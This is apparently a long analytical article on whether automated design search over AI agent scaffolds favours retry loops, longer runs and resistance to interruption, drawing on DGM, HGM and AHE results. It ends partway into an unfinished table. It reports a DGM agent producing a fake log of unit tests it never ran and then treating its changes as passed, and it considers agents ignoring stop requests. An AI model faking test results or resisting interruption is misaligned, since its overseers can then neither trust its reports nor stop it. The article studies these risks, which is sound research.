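# Whether automated search over AI agent designs favours persistence and resistance to being stopped

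## Agent scaffolds, automated design search and the ways a run ends

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run commands, search the web and carry on over many steps towards a goal. Engineers usually write that software by hand. In recent years, several research groups have automated part of this work with a program that changes the software, measures how many test problems the changed agent solves, and builds further on the versions it keeps. Some of the resulting agents match or beat hand-made ones. But an agent that tries again after a failure will, other things being equal, solve more test problems than one that quits, so this kind of search may produce agents that rarely give up and may also be hard to stop.

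Whether the worry is sound depends on which parts of the software the search can change, what it measures, and what "stopping" means in a given case.

### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The scaffold is the surrounding code, prompts, tools and control flow that make it an agent. Many papers call this a harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Its list of harness parts includes the instructions and tools, the isolated environment in which commands run, the logic that determines what happens after each step, and settings such as token limits.

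*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early coding agent, gives a model a bug report from a public software project and a copy of the project's code. At each step the model returns a short thought and one command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model usually starts by writing a small script that reproduces the bug or by searching for the file where it arises. From about the fifth step, it repeatedly edits some lines, runs the code and reads the result. At the end it submits its changes as a patch, and the benchmark runs the project's own tests on the patched code.

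Small decisions in the scaffold matter a good deal. SWE-agent rejects an edit that would introduce a syntax error and asks the model to try again. If the model's reply is malformed, the scaffold repeats the request until it gets a valid one. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of a set of 300 tasks with this scaffold and 11% with a plain Linux shell. Engineers wrote the retries by hand, so scaffolds already had some persistence before any automated search.

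*SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys several quite different designs from other teams: mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, RepairAgent restricts the tools available at each stage, and Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Designers hardly need to consider when a fixed sequence should stop, because it ends after the last step, but they do need to consider this when the model decides what to do next.

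### One turn of a scaffold search

A scaffold search automates the trial and error that Yang and colleagues did by inspection. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes any such search by three components: the space of designs it can represent, the algorithm that explores the space, and the function that evaluates each design. This function gives each scaffold a score, which the search uses to compare scaffolds. Hu and colleagues note that the function could evaluate cost, latency or safety as well as performance. In their experiments they score performance, using measures such as the success rate, which is the usual choice.

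The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with test results. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command-line tool and a file editor, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants.

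Each turn starts with a random draw of a parent agent from the archive, weighted towards agents that score well and have few working children so far. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent's failure on one task, using the parent's code, the log of that task, the patch it produced and the benchmark's private tests, which the parent never saw. o1 must propose one general improvement rather than a fix for the particular bug. The prompt also contains standing advice from the researchers, including a ban on loops with no exit condition, because they can leave the agent stuck.

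The parent then receives the proposed improvement as a software issue and works on it much as it would on any other, except that it edits its own code. This makes it the proposer, the agent that writes the change. For example, the first agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, and one change to its file editor let it view a range of lines and replace a single string. The underlying language model stays the same throughout. So do the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which lie outside the editable surface, the part of the system that the search may alter.

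The child next attempts ten benchmark tasks, as a check that it works at all, and promising agents go on to larger sets. The DGM then adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if its score has not risen. In the main experiment, the best agent's lineage includes two agents that scored lower than their parents.

So the score acts on the DGM mainly through the choice of parents. The loop that Seong and colleagues propose is stricter, because each new version starts from the best scaffold so far and counts as a regression if it fails to beat the best score so far. This is a company's proposal, with no experiments yet. Whatever raises the score tends to spread under either rule, though it should spread faster under the stricter one.

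After 80 turns, the DGM's best agent solved 50% of the tasks in its SWE-bench evaluation, compared with 20% for the initial agent. SWE-bench is a collection of real software issues with tests. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old, but the procedure matters more here than the scores.

Two other searches come up often in this literature. In ADAS (Hu and colleagues), a fixed "meta agent" writes each new agent from an archive of earlier ones, so the search never changes the meta agent itself. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree search over workflows written as code. It changes the prompts and the order of operations but keeps the model, its sampling temperature and its output format fixed.

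All three share the cycle that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate". No step in that cycle refers to how an agent stops, so stopping behaviour changes only if it affects the score, if the acceptance rule tests for it, or if a proposer happens to alter it while working on something else.

### Four ways a run ends

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It can end in four ways:

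1. The agent judges the task done and hands in its work.
2. The agent gives up, ending the run although it has not solved the task and does not claim to have.
3. The budget runs out. A budget is the steps, tokens, time or attempts that the run may use, and many scaffolds also count money.
4. Someone interrupts. During the run, an authorised person or system signals that the agent should stop or change course.

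A termination condition is a rule in the software that ends a run, such as a step limit or a test for whether the task is finished. The simplest such test looks for a marker. In mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold treats a task as finished when a command's output begins with a set phrase (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The model produces this phrase when it judges the task finished, and it can be wrong. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that produced a fake log of unit tests it had never run. The log stayed in its context, and the agent later took its changes to have passed. Designers therefore often add a checker, a component that judges whether an attempt succeeded and so whether to try again. A checker guards against finishing too early and is also the natural place to attach a retry loop.

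Some scaffolds give the agent no way to give up, so this way of ending a run is easy to overlook. Gulati writes that a mini-SWE-agent run ends when the agent submits or when it reaches a cost or step limit. A badly formatted reply or a command that takes too long only adds an error message to the conversation, and the loop continues. If the model has no working fix, it can submit a patch that will probably fail or keep going until the limit. A success-rate benchmark would score a failed patch, a run that reached the limit and an honest "I could not solve this" all as zero.

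SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task, and when a run exceeded it, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed. Yang and colleagues found that the agent had submitted before the budget ran out in 93% of solved tasks, but in only 69% of all tasks. Since 286 of the 2,294 tasks were solved, these shares imply a success rate of about 17% for runs that submitted in time and under 3% for the rest. Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not help much. This is some evidence against the idea that longer runs always do better, though it comes from one scaffold with a 2024 model that often got stuck repeating failed edits. It also concerns extending a single attempt rather than making several new ones.

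A budget limit may not stop an agent immediately. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets a developer cap the turns or tokens of a call, but according to its documentation, the loop checks the caps only at the start of each turn. Any tool the model has already requested runs to completion first. Without these caps, a call has no turn or token limit. *Stop Conditions*, from the InstructorPHP library, describes "continuation overrides", which can suppress a stop signal raised by another part of the program. There are ordinary reasons to want this feature, but it means that in some scaffolds a few lines of code elsewhere can cancel a limit. Other limits are set outside the scaffold. The DGM's experimenters ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a strict time limit on each execution.

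The first three endings depend on the state of the task or the account, while an interruption depends on what somebody else wants. It can come when the agent is doing well and has plenty of budget left. For example, a user may see halfway through a run that the bug report was mistaken, or that the agent is about to edit the wrong project. Nothing has failed from the agent's side, and one more step might finish the task as originally written, but the user no longer wants it finished.

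An interruption can take effect in two ways. An operator can shut down the process from outside, in which case it does not matter whether the model would comply, as long as the shutdown works and nothing restarts the run. Or the user can send a message telling the agent to stop, which works only if the scaffold delivers the message to the model, the model complies, and the scaffold then ends the run. A design that reads new messages only after a long series of retries would fail to deliver the message in time, even if the model would have complied.

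### Persistence, corrigibility and the question

Persistence here means continuing to work on a task after a failure, an obstacle or a reason to stop. The definition deliberately includes both rerunning a failing test with a new fix, which is most of what people want from a coding agent, and carrying on after the user has said "stop", which almost nobody wants.

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its authorised operators stop, correct or change it. This is separate from how persistently it works on a task. An agent might make twenty attempts at a bug and still halt at the first request, which makes it both persistent and corrigible. Another might abandon hard tasks after one try yet ignore a user who asks it to leave a file alone, so it is neither. A high number of retries is therefore not enough to show that an agent lacks corrigibility.

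The worry about scaffold search has two steps. The first is whether the score favours persistence. It plausibly does when the score is only a success rate and extra attempts carry no penalty, but less so when time counts. Seong and colleagues, for example, would break ties between equally successful scaffolds in favour of the faster one.

The second step is whether this kind of persistence carries over to limits and interruptions. It could do so in several ways. A search that can edit a step limit could raise it to allow more attempts. Retry code that treats every early ending as a failure could restart a run that a user had cancelled. A prompt that tells the model never to settle for an unfinished task might affect how it responds when asked to leave one unfinished. But a scaffold can just as easily retry after a failed test and exit on a cancel signal, and a search can add the retries without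 changing the exit. Evidence for the first step is therefore not yet evidence for the second. A direct test would interrupt scaffolds produced by search and scaffolds written by hand under the same conditions and compare what they do. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

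## Why a success-rate score favours designs that keep trying

Suppose a scaffold search compares two versions of a coding agent that differ only in what they do after a failed attempt. The first submits the failed patch, and the second starts again. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the second version will usually win. A short calculation shows how large its lead is and when that lead nearly disappears.

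### The gain from trying again

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a task. Assume for now that attempts are independent, so one failure does not change the odds of the next try, and that the scaffold has a perfect checker, which always recognises a correct solution. The agent then fails only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3, that is 0.30 with one attempt, 0.66 with three and 0.83 with five. The success rate rises because the model gets more chances and the scaffold keeps the attempt that worked, even though the model is no better at fixing bugs.

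The idea is older than scaffold search. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the chance of getting at least one correct answer keeps rising as the number of samples grows by several orders of magnitude. But Iyengar (2026) points out in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a benchmark grades only the answer the agent submits. Something has to choose that answer from the samples, and real checkers make mistakes.

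Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. The scaffold allows three attempts and hands in the first one the checker accepts, or the last one if the checker rejects them all. With p = 0.3, an attempt has a 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 chance of being correct and accepted, and a 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 chance of being wrong and accepted. The checker therefore accepts each attempt with chance 0.41, and about 66% of accepted attempts (0.27 / 0.41) are correct. It accepts at least one of the three with chance 1 − 0.59³ = 0.79, so the chance that the scaffold hands in an accepted attempt that is correct is 0.79 × 0.66 ≈ 0.52. Cases in which the checker rejects all three attempts but the third is correct add another 0.01, bringing the scaffold's success rate to about 0.53.

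Iyengar proves a general version of the main term. If a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of success with N attempts is (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). The formula includes no fallback, so a task fails if the checker accepts nothing. As N grows, this chance rises towards a / s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. In the example the ceiling is 0.66.

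The table below continues the example. The scaffold stops as soon as the imperfect checker accepts an attempt, so the last column gives the average number of attempts it makes.

| Attempts allowed | Success, perfect checker | Success, imperfect checker | Average attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 2.4 |

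Allowing three attempts instead of one adds 23 points to the success rate, while allowing ten instead of three adds only 12 more. The three-attempt version also makes nearly twice as many attempts per task as the single-attempt version. This makes the runs cost more, but the success rate doesn't include that cost.

The error rates in the example are invented but within a realistic range. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared several checkers on 80 runs of an airline customer-service agent. A language model acting as judge accepted 10% of the bad runs and rejected 21% of the good ones. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list accepted 21% of the bad runs and rejected 12% of the good ones. With the judge's error rates, the three-attempt design would reach 0.55 instead of 0.53. But if the checker accepted right and wrong attempts equally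 often, the success rate would stay at 0.30 however many attempts the scaffold allowed.

### From a higher score to more descendants

How much a higher score helps a design depends on the search's rule for using scores. For the DGM's random draw of parents, Zhang and colleagues give every agent in the archive with a less than perfect score the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

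Here α is the agent's score, and n is the number of its children that can still edit a codebase. The program draws parents with probability proportional to w. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for low scores, 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and close to 1 for high scores. The 10 sets how steeply the curve climbs in the middle. The second factor favours agents with few such children.

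The first factor is 0.119 for an agent that scores 0.30 and 0.584 for the retrying version, which scores 0.534 before rounding. If both have the same number of working children, the retry loop multiplies the agent's weight by about 4.9. In an archive of ten childless agents, nine scoring 0.30 and one with the retry loop, the program would pick the retrying agent in about 35% of draws, compared with 10% without the loop.

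The second factor, by contrast, lowers the agent's weight as it has children. After four working children, its weight is down to 0.117, about the same as that of a childless agent scoring 0.30. But the children start from its code, so unless the proposer removes the loop, each child joins the archive with the loop, a score probably near 0.53 and no children of its own. Many of the draws that the parent loses therefore go to its descendants.

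The pressure weakens at high success rates because the formula's sigmoid flattens at the top. If p were 0.8, three attempts with the same checker would raise the success rate from 0.80 to 0.94, but the agent's weight would rise by only about 4%. So the formula rewards retrying most when agents solve perhaps a third to a half of the tasks, which is roughly where the DGM's agents were in 2025. A rule that keeps a change only when it beats the best score so far, like the one in the loop that Seong and colleagues propose, does not flatten, so a 14-point gain would count equally anywhere on the scale.

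### Large effects and noise

A search can only estimate the success rate, because it runs each agent on a limited number of tasks. With 60 tasks and a true rate of 0.30, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60), or about 6 points. This treats the tasks as a random sample. An agent's score would vary somewhat less if it were rerun on the same 60 tasks, because it solves some of them every time and others never. The difference between two agents scored separately has a standard error of about 9 points. Retrying adds 23 points in the example, so the improvement will usually be visible in the scores.

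A gain of 2 percentage points is usually too small to distinguish from chance. In the DGM's formula, a true improvement from 0.30 to 0.32 raises an agent's weight by 19%. An agent that hasn't improved from 0.30, but by luck scores one standard error higher on its 60 tasks, has its weight raised by about 65%.

Zhang and colleagues allow for some of this by scoring in stages. After the first check on 10 tasks, agents that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. The researchers chose the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in preliminary runs. They probably didn't run every agent on all 200 tasks because of the cost, which was about $350 for one evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Of the two agents in the example, normally only the retrying one would clear 40%.

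Scores on larger task sets are also noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that the DGM used, with three models and two scaffolds. Single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated each of eight baseline settings three times and found noise floors between 0.87 and 4.00 points. According to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs over the 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The DGM tested each candidate far less than that.

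Wang and Qi ran into the same problem with a loop that chose among eight versions of an agent's prompt. They expected weaker checkers to pick worse versions, and the data leaned that way, but they had only 20 held-out tasks and estimate that they needed about 220 to establish it. The effect was hard to detect partly because the versions were so alike that the one a perfect checker would choose was only 7 points better than the average.

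Retrying is therefore one of the fairly few changes that raise the score enough to influence a search that tests on a few dozen tasks. A change that adds one point or none spreads or disappears mostly because of luck and whatever else is in the same scaffold. If the first agent with a good retry loop also handles cancelled commands badly, its descendants will probably inherit both traits.

### Why giving up earns nothing

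A success rate also favours retrying because it gives zero to both an honest admission of failure and a wrong patch. If another attempt has chance q of solving the task, trying again has an expected score of q and stopping scores zero, so trying again is better whenever q is above zero. With a penalty of c for each attempt, it would make sense to stop once q fell below c, but the DGM's weight formula has no such penalty.

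Iyengar measures how much withholding doubtful patches lowers the success rate. The data are coding-agent attempts on SWE-bench Verified, publicly released by R2E-Gym, in which a language model also estimates how likely each patch is to be right. With one attempt per task, submitting every patch solves 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 solves 25.1%, because this filter rejects some correct patches and the agent has no second try. A user who has to review the patches might well prefer the cautious version, since it also withholds wrong ones, but its success rate is about seven points lower.

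The checker becomes useful when the agent can try again. Iyengar's proposed method for allocating the budget uses no checker with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. A search that selects designs by the same kind of score should tend to keep checkers that come with a retry loop and drop those that only make the agent sometimes admit failure. This is an inference from these figures, as Iyengar did not run a scaffold search.

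Question-answering benchmarks often treat abstaining in the same way. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 hard questions about Korean subjects for agents that search the web. It records "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, but neither adds to accuracy. On a sample of 60 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 26 correctly and 24 wrongly and gave no answer to 10. Four native Korean speakers, with 30 minutes per question, answered 9 correctly and 7 wrongly and ran out of time on the other 44. The model was better at finding answers, but the people's accuracy would have been the same if they had guessed wrongly on those 44 questions instead of leaving them blank.

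The choice of tasks also favours designs that keep trying. To avoid wasting compute on impossible tasks, Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had filtered so that every task should be solvable. This is sensible for measuring coding ability, but it means that the search contains no task on which stopping is the right answer. In ordinary work, a bug report may describe behaviour that the project's developers intended, or a fix may need a password that the agent does not have. An instruction such as "after three failures, tell the user that the task may be impossible" could be valuable in those cases, but it could not raise the score on the filtered set. A different benchmark could give credit for stopping correctly.

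### Where more attempts buy little

The retry formula assumed the same p for every task, but real tasks vary widely in difficulty. In data that Iyengar analyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in a set of 128 maths problems 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Coding agents show a similar pattern. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 have not been solved by any of the 175 systems in the benchmark's public results, and 67 are each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

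Suppose that the average of 0.30 comes from two equal groups of tasks, one with p = 0.6 and one with p = 0. Three attempts with the imperfect checker now give 0.42 instead of 0.53, and the retrying agent's weight in the DGM rises by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.9. Retrying the tasks with p = 0 wastes money but does not lower the score, so the agent still has an advantage, though it is about half as large.

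Repeated attempts at a task can also fail for the same reason. If the model misreads a bug report the same way each time, a fresh start leads to the same wrong patch. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports three runs of one expense task for each model. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, so a second try could have helped it a great deal, but a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three.

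Checkers repeat their mistakes too. In the airline test, the four bad runs that the judge accepted all came from one task, and the eight good runs it rejected came from two. If a checker reliably accepts wrong answers on some task, the loop ends at the first wrong attempt, so a higher limit on attempts makes no difference. Adding more judges may not help either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one maths data set fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

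An imperfect checker does the most damage on hard tasks. With the error rates from the worked example, 66% of accepted attempts are correct when p is 0.3, but only 19% when p is 0.05. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a related general result: the more attempts a task needs before the checker first accepts one, the higher the expected chance that the accepted answer is wrong. A stronger model has a higher p, which raises the ceiling, but it doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the checker's error rate can change with the model. On one set of programming tasks, the share of wrong solutions that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, though both models are now old.

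If attempts are independent and tasks are equally hard, a design that quits has a higher success rate than one that retries only if the checker accepts wrong solutions more readily than correct ones. In the other cases above, the gain from extra attempts shrinks towards zero, so a search would barely favour either design.

A hard time limit can reverse the comparison. Suppose the scaffold deletes a rejected patch before trying again, and time runs out during the second attempt. In the worked example, this design solves 27% of the tasks, because it deletes correct patches that the checker rejected, while the single-attempt design solves 30%. A search under such a limit should favour designs that finish early. It might also find a design that saves the rejected patch, keeps working and submits the saved patch just before the deadline, which respects the limit but is almost as persistent.

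An agent has more reason to leave a task alone when its tasks share a budget. Iyengar simulated this for programming problems, using measured success rates. One policy stopped working on a problem as soon as the checker accepted a solution. It then spent its next attempt on whichever open problem offered the best chance of a correct acceptance relative to the budget it would use, so it moved away from problems where attempts kept failing. With an average budget of 16 units per problem, it solved 7.8% of the problems, compared with 7.1% for a plan fixed in advance. This small gain came from stopping, even though the score was only the share of problems solved. In the DGM, the time limit applies to each execution separately, so an agent gains nothing on one task by stopping early on another.

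### Longer searches and higher effort

So far, persistence has meant starting a fresh attempt. A scaffold can also let one attempt run longer or have the model reason more before it acts, but the evidence that these raise the success rate is more mixed.

Lee and colleagues allowed each model up to ten search calls per question and compared the questions it got right with those it got wrong. Nine of the ten models with usable results made more calls on the questions they got wrong, though for one of the nine the difference was negligible. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 calls on right answers and 9.2 on wrong ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 7.5 and 9.8. The exception was A.X-4.0, a Korean model that searched very little overall and even less on the questions it got wrong.

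Hard questions lead to both more searching and more wrong answers, so the correlation doesn't show that searching causes errors. It would appear even if every extra call helped a little. Lee and colleagues make a similar point, so they ran a small controlled test, doubling the limit to 20 calls on 100 questions. Accuracy went from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B-it and from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE-236B-A23B. With 100 questions and one run each, neither change is clearly more than noise. The researchers interpret the failed runs as showing that the models had often found relevant pages and then lost track of which candidate met which condition. More calls do not obviously fix that, but a fresh attempt at least starts without the confusion.

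AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, shows a similar association. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts 707 runs there that exceeded their step budget, 94% of which human annotators had labelled as failures. Yang and colleagues also found that SWE-agent runs that exhausted the budget rarely succeeded. Both findings have the same weakness as evidence, because hard tasks take longer to run.

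More reasoning effort raised scores in *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives an agent four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The benchmark then runs the agent's code from scratch and scores the resulting model on a scale where 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the theoretical best. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196, with a standard error of 0.027 on the difference. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the only ones tested at the lowest setting, the median number of evaluations an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16. The median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. A search that compared only scores would select the highest setting, even though it cost about twenty times as much for about double the score.

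Chi and colleagues think that effort worked mainly by getting agents to try bolder changes. The share of submissions that altered how the model learns, rather than settings such as training length, rose from 8% to 64%. Those submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. Stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the changes themselves.

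Nineteen runs scored zero because they produced no usable model. Twelve of those were at the two lowest effort settings and only one was at each of the two highest, so the four-hour limit did not favour agents that did less. But an agent that left the repository unchanged would have scored about 0.1, higher than 124 of the 290 runs. An ordinary success rate gives no such credit for leaving working code alone.

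More effort or more money also did not always help. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, with 0.288, and got 0.225 at maximum effort. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on average, at less than half the median cost. Each setting was run only once per task, so the drop could be chance, but a search free to set the effort level would not necessarily choose the maximum.

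## Retry loops and larger budgets in the designs that searches have found

If a success-rate score favours trying again, the agents that searches produce should contain retry loops. Most papers show too little of the evolved code to check this, but Zhang and colleagues print the changes that led to the DGM's best agents. They ran the search once on SWE-bench and once on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, so there are two agents to examine.

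### Ten changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents

The table lists the changes in the order in which the paper prints them.

| Search | Change | Effect on attempts and run length |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Try again if the patch is empty or alters only test files | Up to three attempts instead of one |
| SWE-bench | View a range of lines in a file | None directly |
| SWE-bench | Replace a single string instead of the whole file | None directly |
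| SWE-bench | Summarise old messages when the conversation is too long for the model | The run continues where it used to fail with an error |
| SWE-bench | Collect several patches, test them and choose one | Always three attempts |
| SWE-bench | Show earlier patches and test results to the next attempt | Same number of attempts, sometimes one model call fewer |
| Polyglot | Test each attempt and try again with the results | Up to three attempts, ending early if the tests pass |
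| Polyglot | Add finer editing commands and an undo command | None directly |
| Polyglot | Revise the command that inserts text | None directly |
| Polyglot | Report test results in more detail and advise the next attempt | Same number of attempts |

Both lists begin with a retry loop. In the SWE-bench agent, the loop restores the original code after a rejected patch and starts a new session with an instruction to change the main source files. It ends at the first patch that alters a source file, which is a very weak check because it doesn't test whether the patch works.

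A later change removes that early exit. The agent now gathers up to three acceptable patches, runs the project's existing tests on each and has another model choose the best. The loop also allows only three attempts in total, so with the default settings the agent makes exactly three on every task, even if its first patch passes every test. The Polyglot agent, by contrast, stops as soon as an attempt passes its tests.

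The change that summarises old messages is easier to miss because it contains no visible loop. When the conversation exceeds the model's limit, the new code condenses the older messages, keeps the last two intact and sends the request again. If those two messages are too long, the same error occurs and the function calls itself again. The printed code sets no limit on these repeats, so only Python's limit on nested calls or the sandbox's time limit would end them. The function could therefore repeat many times without the kind of endless loop the researchers had banned.

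Four of the ten changes allow more attempts or longer runs, two pass more information from one attempt to the next, and four concern the editing tool. None lowers the number of attempts or makes the agent give up sooner. The only saving in the workflow is small. The SWE-bench agent eventually stops consulting the other model when one patch clearly has the best test result. The editing changes may also save tokens, but the paper doesn't measure this.

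The added persistence is modest, though. Neither agent makes more than three attempts, and whoever launches the agent can set the number to one with a command-line option. None of the ten changes alters how the agent responds to a user who wants it to stop. Between attempts, the loops check only patches, test results and counters.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and SICA

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, start from the DGM's code but choose parents differently. They argue that a high-scoring agent can have disappointing descendants, so their system, the HGM, rates each agent by the number of tasks that it and all its descendants have solved, divided by the number they have attempted. It then draws parents at random, favouring high ratings more strongly as the search budget runs down.

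Pooling should make selection more sensitive to traits that pass from parent to child, such as retry loops. With 600 evaluations across a family instead of 60 for one agent, the standard error in the earlier example would fall from about 6 points to about 2. This would make a small benefit shared by the whole family easier to detect, but the pooled figure also includes the effect of everything else the family has in common.

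The same paper compares the HGM with the DGM and with SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always modifies the best agent so far. Each search had 800 task evaluations and began with an agent that solved 40% of a 60-task SWE-bench set. The best agents solved 56.7% for the HGM, 53.3% for the DGM and 50.0% for SICA. These gaps are only two tasks each, so they are weak evidence about which search is best. The HGM used far less computing time than the DGM, 517 allocated CPU-hours against 1,231.

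This comparison lists "infinite loop" in place of a running time for SICA. After 360 evaluations, SICA's self-improvement process kept sending queries that were too long for the model's context window, the same kind of error that the DGM's message summary handles. Repeating the error did not raise SICA's score, so the loop is better explained as a fault than as a behaviour selected for its score.

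Wang, Piękos and colleagues also inspected the HGM's evolved code by hand. One agent, when told to modify itself once, makes several modifications in a row, and the code excerpt in the paper includes a function that tries to diagnose and repair errors automatically. The researchers call this agent "self-motivated", though a simpler description is that its scaffold contains a loop. They present selected examples rather than a whole lineage, so the paper does not show how common such loops were.

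The example does show a weakness in how searches count their budgets. The theoretical part of the paper assumes that each self-modification uses one unit of budget, but this agent makes several that together count as one. Similarly, the 800-evaluation limit counts one evaluation whether the agent attempts the task once or three times. A design can therefore do more computation inside each run without using more of the search's budget, unless it reaches a time limit.

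The researchers gave agents one hour per run in the comparison above. For a larger search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they allowed five hours to avoid eliminating strong agents that needed more time. That search raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the researchers chose the longer limit before the search began, it is not evidence that selection favours longer runs.

### Edits that make runs shorter

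Another search, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), produced edits in both directions. AHE changes an agent's prompts, tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and examined its edits in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*.

The proposer usually began with the prompt, adding rules such as producing the required files early and watching the budget. If written advice stopped helping, the proposer wrote code instead. Some of this code reminds the agent to hand in its work after a set number of turns or amount of time. Other code blocks the agent from finishing while a required file is missing or unverified. The reminders shorten runs and the blocks prolong them, but both can raise the score, because an agent can fail by running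 out of time or by stopping before the work is done.

The researchers also tried a variant that revises the scaffold separately for each task, which they call harness scaling. Its edits often replaced repeated status checks with compact sequences of commands, skipped unnecessary setup and set explicit limits on the number of messages. Other edits allowed longer timeouts for slow installations or added tests before submission. In one case, an agent spent so many turns checking on a download that it timed out before training began. With new instructions to run installations in the background and avoid repeated checks, it passed on the next attempt.

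The paper gives six such cases in detail, two of which deal directly with waiting or timeouts. The download case shortens the run. The other, which compiles a large program, lengthens the shell timeout but also replaces repeated pauses with a more efficient wait. The remaining four mostly supply facts or procedures for the particular task. The researchers don't count the edits across all their runs, so it is unknown whether edits more often shorten runs or prolong them. Still, when wasted time causes failures, a search can find edits that shorten the run.

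### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent uses more computation per task than the initial agent, so part of its higher score may come from the extra attempts. Giving the initial agent three attempts and the same method of choosing among patches would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control. By the retry formula, an agent that solves 20% of tasks would solve 49% with three independent attempts and a perfect checker, close to the best agent's 50%. The real gain from retrying is surely smaller, because tasks differ in difficulty and the checker makes mistakes.

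An intermediate score helps narrow this down. The researchers report 40.5% for an agent that edited files by replacing single strings instead of rewriting the whole file. This appears to be the agent after the third change in the table. If the list is chronological, the agent at that stage retried only after an empty or test-only patch. The later changes, including three attempts on every task, added 9.5 points.

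That suggests always making three attempts accounts for at most about a third of the 30-point gain. The better editing tool and the earlier, conditional retries account for most of the rest, but the paper's results don't separate their effects. The last 9.5 points are also fewer than the retry formula predicts. With the imperfect checker from the earlier example, three attempts would take an agent from 40.5% to about 66%. Real attempts evidently add much less, probably because the agent fails the same hard tasks each time.

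Some of the apparent gain on Polyglot came from the choice of tasks. The agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to estimate scores during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is what one would expect if the search had partly selected agents that suited those 50 tasks or were lucky on them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a search does better than extra attempts. They point out that earlier papers on this kind of search, including the Meta-Harness paper, had not compared it with simple repetition at an equal budget. (Meta-Harness gives its proposer earlier code, scores and run logs.) In their experiment, every method could use five attempts per task and began with the same scaffold, which gave the model only a command-line tool.

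One method made five independent attempts and chose among them. Another gave each new attempt a summary of the previous one. AHE used the attempts to improve one scaffold for all tasks, while harness scaling improved a separate scaffold for each task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | No tests available | Tests available, any of five attempts succeeds |
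|---|---|---|
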